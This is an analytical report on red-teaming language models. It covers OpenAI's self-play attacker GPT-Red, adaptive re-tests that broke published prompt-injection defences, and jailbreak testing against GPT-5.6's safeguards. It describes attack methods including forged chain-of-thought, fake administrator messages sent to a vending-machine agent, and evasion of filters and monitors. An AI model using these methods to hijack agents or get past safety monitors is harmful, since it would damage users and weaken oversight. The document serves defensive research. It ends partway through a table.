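OpenAI ran several smaller experiments to find out what self-play adds. Most used the rule-breaking tasks from Guo and colleagues' *IH-Challenge*, with an attacker that had not been trained to refuse requests and a defender from the GPT-5 series.

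The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training, as the theory of repeated rounds predicts. The attacker would find a strategy, the defender would learn to resist it, and the attacker would move on to another. It started with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and developed more elaborate deceptions only later, which shows that it did not find one trick and stop learning.

But the same pattern could come from two models cycling, each returning to old strategies that the other no longer counters. To check, OpenAI saved both models at different stages and tested every saved attacker against every saved defender. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking all the defenders, and early attackers did poorly. A cycling attacker would have lost some of its ability to beat older defenders, so this is good evidence of real progress, at least on these tasks.

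OpenAI gives the results of the most direct test of the first claim in one sentence of its paper, without any figures. The company trained an attacker alone, against a defender that didn't learn. This attacker did better than the self-play attacker against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to suffer mode collapse.

If this holds up, whether repeated rounds of self-play produce the strongest attacks depends on the target. Self-play better suits a developer who wants an attacker that will work on next year's model. A criminal who wants to break one released product would do better to train against that product alone, since it may stay the same for months. A defender that has withstood a strong self-play attacker might still be broken by one that is weaker overall but trained specifically against it.

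OpenAI compared defenders trained through self-play, in which the attacker also learns, with defenders trained against either of two frozen attackers. One frozen attacker wrote its attacks without help, and the other could test and revise them on the current defender. Defenders trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up most robust to held-out direct injections. Paulus and colleagues found a similar but uneven benefit. In both cases, it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if the developer used the attacker's share of the computing power to generate more attacks from a frozen model.

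Some of GPT-Red's strength also comes from being able to revise its attacks, an advantage that doesn't require joint training. In a separate experiment with a frozen attacker, OpenAI compared independent attempts with a sequence in which the attacker could use each reply to improve the next attempt. For the same number of queries, the sequence succeeded more often, and the gap widened with more queries. Jain and colleagues had found the same with attackers that could see their own history.

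### One opponent or many

The experiments disagree about whether a learning defender keeps attacks varied:

| Study | Attacker's opponents | What happened to its attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One frozen defender | One tactic made up 86% |
| Liu and colleagues | One learning defender, with private reasoning | No tactic exceeded 30% |
| Liu and colleagues | One learning defender, without private reasoning | Least varied of their three attackers |
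| Bullwinkel and colleagues | One learning defender | Variety collapsed |
| Tan and colleagues | One learning defender and several other models, with a penalty for repetition | Stayed varied |
| OpenAI | One learning defender | Often narrowed to one class of attack |
| OpenAI | Nine frozen defenders | Different attacks for different defenders |

Training the defender alongside the attacker did not guarantee varied attacks, and attacks sometimes stayed varied without it. Against a single defender, the attacks from OpenAI's attacker became less varied even in self-play. When the attacker faced nine frozen models, many attacks that succeeded against one failed when OpenAI tried them on the other eight, so the attacker must have been adjusting to each model. Using one attack on every model would have been simpler, but fewer attacks work on all of them when the models have different strengths.

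The full GPT-Red run combined several defenders with self-play and included older models up to GPT-5.5, so its success doesn't show whether using several defenders or self-play mattered more. For a laboratory without OpenAI's budget, a collection of different frozen models may be more practical, because it costs less to run than a population of models that are all learning, and many capable open-weight models are free to download.

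### GPT-Red against people

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest on indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios or goals. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

That comparison probably overstates how well GPT-Red does relative to people. OpenAI took scenarios that came with a human attack, removed the attack and had its models write new ones. In the original contest, people jointly broke 35% of the scenarios even on the most robust model, so they would very likely have broken more than 13% on an easier one. OpenAI's 13% figure for people therefore seems to be the success rate of individual attacks, not the share of scenarios that competitors broke together. GPT-Red, by contrast, could try an attack on the defender and revise it before submitting.

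OpenAI's own baseline supports this reading. GPT-5.5, without any special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and much better once it could query the defender. A good part of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from practice on the defender. A fairer comparison would give people and GPT-Red the same information and number of tries, then count the scenarios each broke.

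The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, so when both can query the defender, the remaining difference comes from training. GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and it also chose to make more queries. But this comparison measures the value of attack training in general, and an attacker trained against frozen models might have gained just as much.

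OpenAI saw the same advantage in a test on its Codex coding agent, running on a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each worked through ten data-theft tasks and could carry lessons from one to the next. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the test had only ten tasks and three runs per attacker, though training would plausibly matter most where simple attacks fail.

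In a more realistic trial, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The safety-testing company Andon Labs built Vendy, and customers message it through Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The successful attack included false data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the results.

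This result covers only one agent and one set of goals, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real product. The attack could also be blocked outside the model. If the shop's software checked who was an administrator, a message that merely claimed to come from one would have no effect.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

The purpose of GPT-Red was to make later models harder to attack. Once its training was complete, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6. So the released model learned from an attacker that self-play had produced, and wasn't one of the defenders that GPT-Red grew up against. OpenAI tested the result in several ways, and the figures count different things:

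| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Attempts that succeed | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the contest's scenarios | Attempts that succeed | Below 4% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and kinds of task | Attacks that fail | From above 50% to 89% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Attacks that fail | 95.9% |
| Stored human attacks from the contest | Attacks that fail | 100% |

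The 0.05% success rate is the most impressive figure and the easiest to misread. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate in the contest's scenarios higher, at about 3.8%, and points out that the risk adds up over hundreds of attempts. On the same assumption, 20 attempts would give a 54% chance of at least one success. OpenAI notes that this test leaves out the safeguards around the model and so overstates the risk in real products.

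The held-out tests are the hardest. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each area of work, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. Between 11% and nearly half of the attacks in these tests still succeeded. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that more than 90% of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

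Those results show that the training partly carried over to attacks and tasks the model hadn't seen. The gap between 0.05% and almost 50% also shows that quoting one attack success rate for a model can mislead. For a customer who uses GPT-5.6 as a coding agent, the held-out results matter more than those for direct injections in a chat.

Nearly all these tests use GPT-Red or its attacks, and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. Paulus and colleagues' defenders looked more than twice as safe against their own attacker as against GCG, and GPT-5.6 could also be weaker against attacks from other sources. The stored human attacks come from a different source, but people wrote them for the models of 2025, so resisting all of them is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist new attacks the same people designed for it.

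It is also hard to say how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways besides the attacks they trained on. OpenAI says in its paper that it began using GPT-Red's precursors in training with GPT-5.2, but in its announcement it says GPT-5.3. On either account, GPT-5.3, the first model in the contest test, had already learned from an early version of the attacker. The steady fall in successful attacks from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 is therefore a comparison between models with less and more of this training, without a model that had none. Training the same model twice, with and without GPT-Red's attacks, would give a clearer answer.

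OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities and its willingness to answer harmless requests were unaffected. If true, this is important, because models in the smaller studies often became safer but refused more requests or got worse at conversation. One reason may be that the defender is rewarded only if it finishes the user's task.

### The attack that two groups found

GPT-Red's best-known discovery is the fake chain of thought, an attack in which a web page or file contains text that imitates the defender's written reasoning. The text often includes an invented policy and the conclusion that the defender must follow it. The defender mistakes the text for its own earlier reasoning and carries out the instruction. Chris Choquette-Choo of OpenAI compared the attack to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked the sum.

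A defence that looks only for commands could miss this attack, since the text reads like deliberation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had already been trained on which instructions to obey, but not against attacks from self-play, so it is a fair example of a model defended against an older set of threats.

The discovery is weaker evidence that repeated rounds are needed to find such attacks, because a team with no connection to OpenAI says it came up with a very similar one at about the same time. The team told MIT Technology Review about its attack, which it called chain-of-thought forgery, after the magazine published its story. The attack was part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the other team first publicly described its own. OpenAI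 has since added an acknowledgement of concurrent work to its paper, citing Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026).

The outsiders found the attack while working on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had already released and that wasn't learning from their attempts. Skilled people attacking a fixed model thus reached the same idea as a self-play system with enormous computing power. Self-play may still have made the attack more reliable, and it produced many variations to train on. Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, says it is very persistent in working out which version of an attack is most effective.

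### Where people still have the advantage

GPT-Red trained less on images, on attacks that take several messages and on jailbreaks for forbidden content. MIT Technology Review reports that it isn't good at back-and-forth conversations with a target, which human attackers manage easily. Developers therefore can't infer from the low success rates for prompt injection how well GPT-5.6 would resist a user who spends many messages seeking help with a weapon. Liu and colleagues found that training on single messages did much less to stop attacks spread over a conversation.

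OpenAI also acknowledges that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The training program sets GPT-Red's goal and where it may write, while a human tester can question both. Outsiders can't measure this gap by running GPT-Red themselves, because OpenAI keeps it private to stop criminals from using it.

The company's testers now give GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and ask it for every variation it can find. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, called the self-play results very promising but also wants to know where human testing is most needed.

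## Published defences re-tested by attackers who know them

The most direct test of the second claim is to re-attack a defence that its inventors consider sound, knowing exactly how it works. Researchers have done this several times, first with image classifiers and then with language models, and most of the defences have failed. The reasons varied, and repeated rounds of testing would have helped with only some of them.

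### The precedent in image recognition

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. The inventors had claimed they would withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences spoiled the calculation attackers use to work out which way to nudge each pixel, for example by altering each image at random before classifying it. Changes that would fool the classifier still existed, but attackers could no longer find them with the usual search.

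To repair the search, the re-testers averaged over many random alterations. Where a processing step had no usable slope, they calculated as if the step left the image unchanged. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits the inventors had set for the attacker.

The remaining two defences trained the classifier on attacks. Mądry and colleagues' method searches for the worst change to each image throughout training. It kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, and the re-test didn't contradict its inventors' claims. The other method used stored attacks against an earlier model and, to save computing power, added only quick one-step attacks during training. It kept 15% accuracy, even though the attacker could change each pixel only about half as much. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result fits the second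 claim because the better defence had trained against a strong attack aimed at the current model.

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had made the defences sound. They chose thirteen from leading conferences, nearly all for image classifiers and each illustrating a different idea, and reported on every one they chose. All thirteen were much less accurate under attack than their inventors had claimed. The researchers sent their findings to the inventors, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which didn't reply.

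The new attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. Some inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had searched for inputs that scored high on a measure that didn't track the attack's success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Many of the defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, and they blame the inventors' methods rather than a lack of technology.

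### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that research on defences for language models had regressed, with many inventors again testing against fixed lists of old attacks. They picked 12 defences to cover a wide range of techniques and attacked each one with the methods they thought most likely to work. A sample chosen this way can't show what share of all defences would fail, and the benchmarks differed too much to rank the 12.

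The researchers trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning against four of the defences. This model had no safety training, was given the part of the defence's paper that explains the method, and made 32 series of five attempts at each example. They also attacked one of the four, RPO, with GCG, a white-box search. They consider such searches unreliable for language models and slow, since GCG as first published makes 256,000 queries to optimise one short string. They attacked the other eight defences with an evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model scored the results, for at most 800 queries. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences for $20,000 in prizes, and could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

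| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of static or weaker attacks | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks which text to trust, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Retrains the model on a collection of attacks | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
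| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | 0% to 28% on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
| Secret knowledge (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a hidden check on the text | Near zero for Data Sentinel | Every attempt for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

These contrasts make some of the defences look better initially than they were. The table below gives fuller results from AgentDojo, a public set of office tasks for agents. The static attack is AgentDojo's stock template. The attack columns give the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the last column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed.

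| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
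| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the stock attack, so the adaptive test mostly confirmed that they did little. The 1% for Spotlighting came from a model that had already been trained against injections and failed in only 5% of scenarios without Spotlighting. PIGuard and MELON are better examples of how a static test can mislead, because they stopped the stock attack every time but failed in 71% and 89% of scenarios under the adaptive attack. PIGuard also cut the number of tasks Gemini completed by almost half.

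GPT-5 Mini resisted the stock attack in every scenario, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search still beat the undefended model 75% of the time. Spotlighting lowered that to 47%. Nasr and colleagues' claim that prompting defences add no robustness therefore seems too strong for this model. However, they expect a larger search budget to break it as well, and they ran the search only once per scenario, although its results vary a lot between runs.

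At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### How much it helps to know the defence

These results don't show how much attackers gained from knowing the defence and how much from searching hard. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two. The researchers attacked eight defences for agents, including a filter from Protect AI, warnings in the prompt, and retraining. The agents ran on two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attacker could read the parameters of both agent and defence. Every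 defence failed in more than half of 100 test cases.

Plain injections succeeded against undefended agents 56% of the time for Vicuna and 9% for Llama. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than that against defended agents. Only the adaptive attacks were optimised, so their higher success rates don't mean the defences made the agents weaker.

Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defences with text they had optimised against the undefended agent. One defence blocks text that is improbable according to a language model, as optimised gibberish usually is. The other paraphrases incoming text to break up any carefully chosen string.

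| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Blocking improbable text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewriting | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewriting | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns use optimised attacks, so most of the difference comes from fitting the attack to the defence. In most cases, text optimised against a defence worked better on it than text optimised against a different one, so attacks that broke an earlier defence are a poor test of a new one.

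The study is limited because its models were small and weak even for 2025, it didn't test the defences in combination, and it didn't measure how much each defence interfered with ordinary work.

### Gemini before and after retraining

Google DeepMind has published results of static and adaptive attacks on the same defences, followed by a repair and a retest. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, hid instructions in a calendar entry and tried to make Gemini 2.0 copy the user's passport number into it. The attacker didn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same text had to work across many unseen conversations.

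The researchers tested eight defences with three automated search methods. For the static test, they optimised the attacks against undefended Gemini and then switched the defence on. For the adaptive test, they optimised the attacks with the defence already running. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method. The static attack did better in the other eight, probably because the defence gave the search poor feedback without removing the weakness, much as obfuscated gradients do. Since either attack can be the stronger one, testers should run both.

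Shi and colleagues then used their search methods to produce attacks on Gemini 2.0, had a model expand these into thousands more, and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them. They first tested the new model on 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then ran the searches again, this time against the new model, using three methods: the tree search TAP; an actor-critic method, in which one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements; and beam search, which adds random-looking text and keeps whatever helps.

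| Task | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tool used in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (tool used in training) | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (tool used in training) | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (tool held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (tool held out) | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (tool held out) | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

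The training lowered the average across the six tests from 89% to 42%. It almost entirely stopped attacks that rely on random-looking text, even with a tool the model hadn't trained on, but it made little difference to TAP attacks on the calendar. Shi and colleagues say that without the new searches they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. They also suspect that the newer model's greater ability made it more responsive to attacks in plain language, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

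In one of these tests, a single instruction worked better than the training. The instruction, placed after the untrusted text, told the model not to expose private information. It held TAP's success rate in the calendar task to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Similar advice placed before the untrusted text had little effect. But the instruction could also stop the assistant from giving a hotel a passport number when the user wants it to.

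### An old list, a weak search or a wrong assumption

When people call a threat model outdated, they may mean any of three faults, and each needs a different remedy.

A developer who trains or tests a defence on an old list of attacks learns only how it handles that list. MetaSecAlign and Gemini 2.5 are the clearest cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same problem in PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Static attacks rarely succeeded, but adaptive ones succeeded up to 50% of the time. The paper proposes a competing defence, so its writers had a reason to want these three to fail, but the finding agrees with the earlier re-test by people who had no competing defence to promote.

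Another fault is a weak search, in which a defence's developers let the attacker adapt but don't look hard enough for attacks that work. The re-tests of 2018 and 2020 mainly exposed this fault. Data Sentinel is an example from language models. It asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. Its developers trained it against an attacker that tried to evade it and tested it with GCG and other adaptive attacks. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained still got past it every time, by redefining the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon the task.

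The inventors may also wrongly assume that an attacker can't know or change something. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from injected text. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run and 95% when the attacker did. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, and most of the failure came from a weak original test. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, assuming that attackers won't adjust to a filter made a larger difference.

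Assumptions about where an attack can appear also matter. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the inventors of WARD, a defence for web-browsing agents, hardened it against adaptive attacks in text. An attacker who controls a web page can also change its appearance, for instance by adding a pop-up that hides what a click really does.

Repeated rounds are a good remedy for an old list of attacks because each round supplies new ones. They help with a weak search for attacks only if the attacker in the rounds is strong, and Data Sentinel failed despite being trained against an adapting attacker. They won't expose a wrong assumption about the attacker's access if the attacker in the rounds is bound by the same assumption. Of these three faults, only the old list comes from a test becoming outdated, since the other two were present when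 the defences were published. None of these re-tests compared a defence built with rounds against the same defence built without them, so they are stronger evidence that the original tests were poor than that rounds would have made the defences hold up.

### Whether a program can do the adapting

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each of the 13 defences they tested needed its own analysis and no single strategy beat them all. Five years later, two general methods were enough to beat the 12 language-model defences. Once the evolutionary search had a description of MELON, it found, without human help, a way to make an instruction behave differently in the hidden second run. The attacker trained against Data Sentinel began with crude prompts that failed and ended with one that exploited details of that defence.

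People still did much of the work. They chose the attack method for each defence and wrote a separate scoring rule for several of those they attacked by reinforcement learning. They also had to notice when an attacker scored well against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, a result that was not evidence about the defence.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) use models for more of this work in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Their system at Google DeepMind runs several teams of agents at once. Each team starts with a suggested strategy, tries attacks on the target, posts notes for the other teams and can see the best attempts so far. The system saves successful strategies for later targets. It successfully attacked models that had looked robust on public tests, including recent versions of Gemini, and every target resisted attacks less well when the attacking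 model was more capable. The same models look much safer against a weaker attacker, which is another example of weak search making a model seem more robust than it is.

Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that human testing may be close to its limit on the strongest models, since attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But as with GPT-5.6, resisting stored attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist new ones from the same people.

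The swarm's goals were also less harmful than the human competitors'. In each scenario, it had to make the agent call a particular tool with the right details. The tool was unrelated to the user's request, and the call didn't have to do any damage. In one scenario, the user was booking a tutor and the swarm had to make the agent call a tool that logs health readings. The researchers chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass by recognising that an action was dangerous. They argue that an attacker can build a harmful act out of harmless steps. But a model that logs an unnecessary health reading might still refuse to send away a passport number.

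The 2020 conclusion still holds for designing a fair test, but it was too pessimistic about the search, most of which programs can now do. These programs will probably get better as the models that run them improve.

### Whether the re-testers had unfair advantages

Defenders of these methods can fairly object that few real attackers have the advantages these researchers had. The evolutionary search received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial product would rarely reveal. Zhan and colleagues could read the models' parameters. Both Google DeepMind studies attacked Gemini without its outer safeguards, and Shi and colleagues assumed that nobody was monitoring the attacker or limiting his attempts. An outsider attacking the email assistant would lack these advantages, and each failed attempt might alert the company.

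But many of the attacks needed few queries. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Those medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded, but they suggest that an attacker with the two hundred practice attempts in the email example could often succeed. A highly successful attack against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce, and the attacker can then send it to any number of people.

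A defence that determined attackers can break may still stop casual ones. On one task in the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. But such comparisons are noisy. With PromptGuard on, people succeeded more often against five of six models, although a filter that can only block text shouldn't help an attacker. The participants were probably more skilled or persistent in the defended challenges, and similar differences could have exaggerated MELON's benefit.

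It is also unfair to expect everyone who invents a defence to run the rounds of attack and repair that the second claim requires. University groups seldom have the computing power, and the strongest attackers are private. The attacker model in the 2025 re-test was closed, and OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red. According to Kurakin and colleagues, most developers of adaptive attackers share neither code nor models, for fear of misuse. Siren, the one open attacker they could rerun, rarely succeeded even against an older generation of models, so its failure to break a defence is little evidence that the defence works.

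Lack of resources doesn't excuse every weak test, though. The 2020 re-test broke thirteen defences with well-known tools, and the Illinois group led by Zhan used small public models and released its code. Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to try to break their own defences by hand, since inventors know best where the weaknesses are, and to make it easy for other people to attack them.

### Defences that restrict the agent

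Nasr and colleagues left an important group of defences out of their 2025 re-test, those that make the agent settle its plan before it reads any outside text. Injections against these defences were bound to fail in most of the test scenarios. The best known is CaMeL (2025). If a user asks the email assistant for a summary, the plan is to fetch the mail, summarise it and show the result. A hidden instruction to forward files can't add a step to that plan. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and ordinary code checks this before the agent acts. These protections don't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

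*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results from CaMeL's inventors. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used almost three times as much text, but no injection succeeded within the stated threat model. The restriction is less suited to requests such as "do whatever the client asks in her email", which an assistant can't plan for in advance because the plan depends on text that an outsider may have written.

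Developers had tested these systems mostly with static attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive one on a related defence, Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the test was mild, since it used a single handwritten template against a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the old attacks, so the lower success rate suggests that the new attack was weak. The researchers present the result as one small piece of evidence.

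Checks outside the model also did better in a larger test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02% per attack, but they weren't. A program can look for a password that the developer already knows, but it can't recognise dangerous chemistry advice in the same way.

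If these results hold up against stronger attackers, they are an exception to the second claim. Designers of such defences had to state correctly what an outsider can change and what the agent should never do at an outsider's request, but they didn't need rounds of attack to discover which actions to forbid.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that blocked forbidden actions more reliably than it kept injected instructions out of replies when its own designers attacked it. It kept those instructions out of the reply in 94% of static tests and 87% of adaptive ones, while none of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise a forbidden action succeeded. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but the designers also checked the rule on actions exhaustively. With a similar defence in place, a malicious email might be unable to send the user's files anywhere but could still put a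 false statement in the summary.

Restrictions also depend on correct labels for where text came from. If someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request, the system will treat that text as the user's. Restrictions offer little protection against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the answer itself is harmful.

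## Developers' records of attack, repair and retest

Researchers who re-test published defences usually attack prototypes, or models without their outer safeguards. Developers attack the whole product before release and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These records show what repeated attack and repair achieves on real, full-scale systems, but the company selling the model chooses what to measure and publish.

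### What GPT-5.6 had to withstand

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models that the company released in July 2026: Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability. OpenAI rates all three as High for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity, a level at which its rules call for safeguards against severe harm.

OpenAI was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will make slow progress. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to biology. It expects someone trying to make a weapon to need repeated help with failed experiments, so frequent refusals or an account ban would slow them down even if the model gave one dangerous answer. Slowing attackers in this way is easier than blocking every harmful reply.

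OpenAI uses several safeguards to keep the attacker from getting that help. It trains the models to refuse. While Sol or Terra is writing, small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity, and the system pauses the reply if that activity suggests harmful content. Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier that checks for sensitive biology and cybersecurity topics. It passes anything suspicious to a slower reasoning model, which can block the reply. OpenAI can then review, restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger these checks.

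On a deliberately difficult test set, the two-stage monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The other safeguards had to stop the cybersecurity examples it missed, about a fifth of the total.

### The search for a universal jailbreak

OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. One A100 would need 80 years to do this work, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The searches used reinforcement learning, text optimisation and extra computation at the time of the attack.

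OpenAI measured how dangerous a jailbreak was by testing it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best one, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10% of the tasks using the jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that figure fell to 0%.

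The 0% applies to that one jailbreak. A new search of the same size against the repaired system would be a much better test of the repair, but OpenAI doesn't report results from one.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They could read the monitoring model's written reasoning and see the classifiers' labels as they worked, which a real attacker can't do. Some of their testers had worked on several earlier OpenAI releases and brought their techniques with them. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

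UK AISI had similar access, plus the exact wording of the policies the monitor enforces. It reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked again. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

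AISI's results are the card's best evidence of what the repairs achieved, because AISI attacked a system that OpenAI had just repaired. They suggest that OpenAI was blocking particular jailbreaks without removing the underlying weakness. The repairs may still have slowed AISI down, but the card doesn't give the time each round took. An outsider without AISI's access would probably need longer than AISI did.

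OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless work. Users whose request is blocked can retry it on a less capable model.

In biology, Sol itself was more permissive than GPT-5.5. Without the outer safeguards, it gave safe replies to 94.3% of the most dangerous test requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, and answered 98.9% of harmless requests, compared with 91.7%. Without those safeguards, it also resisted jailbreaks spread over a conversation about as well as GPT-5.5. The improvement in July therefore came mostly from the outer safeguards.

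### What changed in August

On 6 August OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for this update, compares the refusal training of the two versions of Sol by the share of replies judged safe, measured without the outer safeguards.

| Test requests | Sol, July | Sol, August |
|---|---|---|
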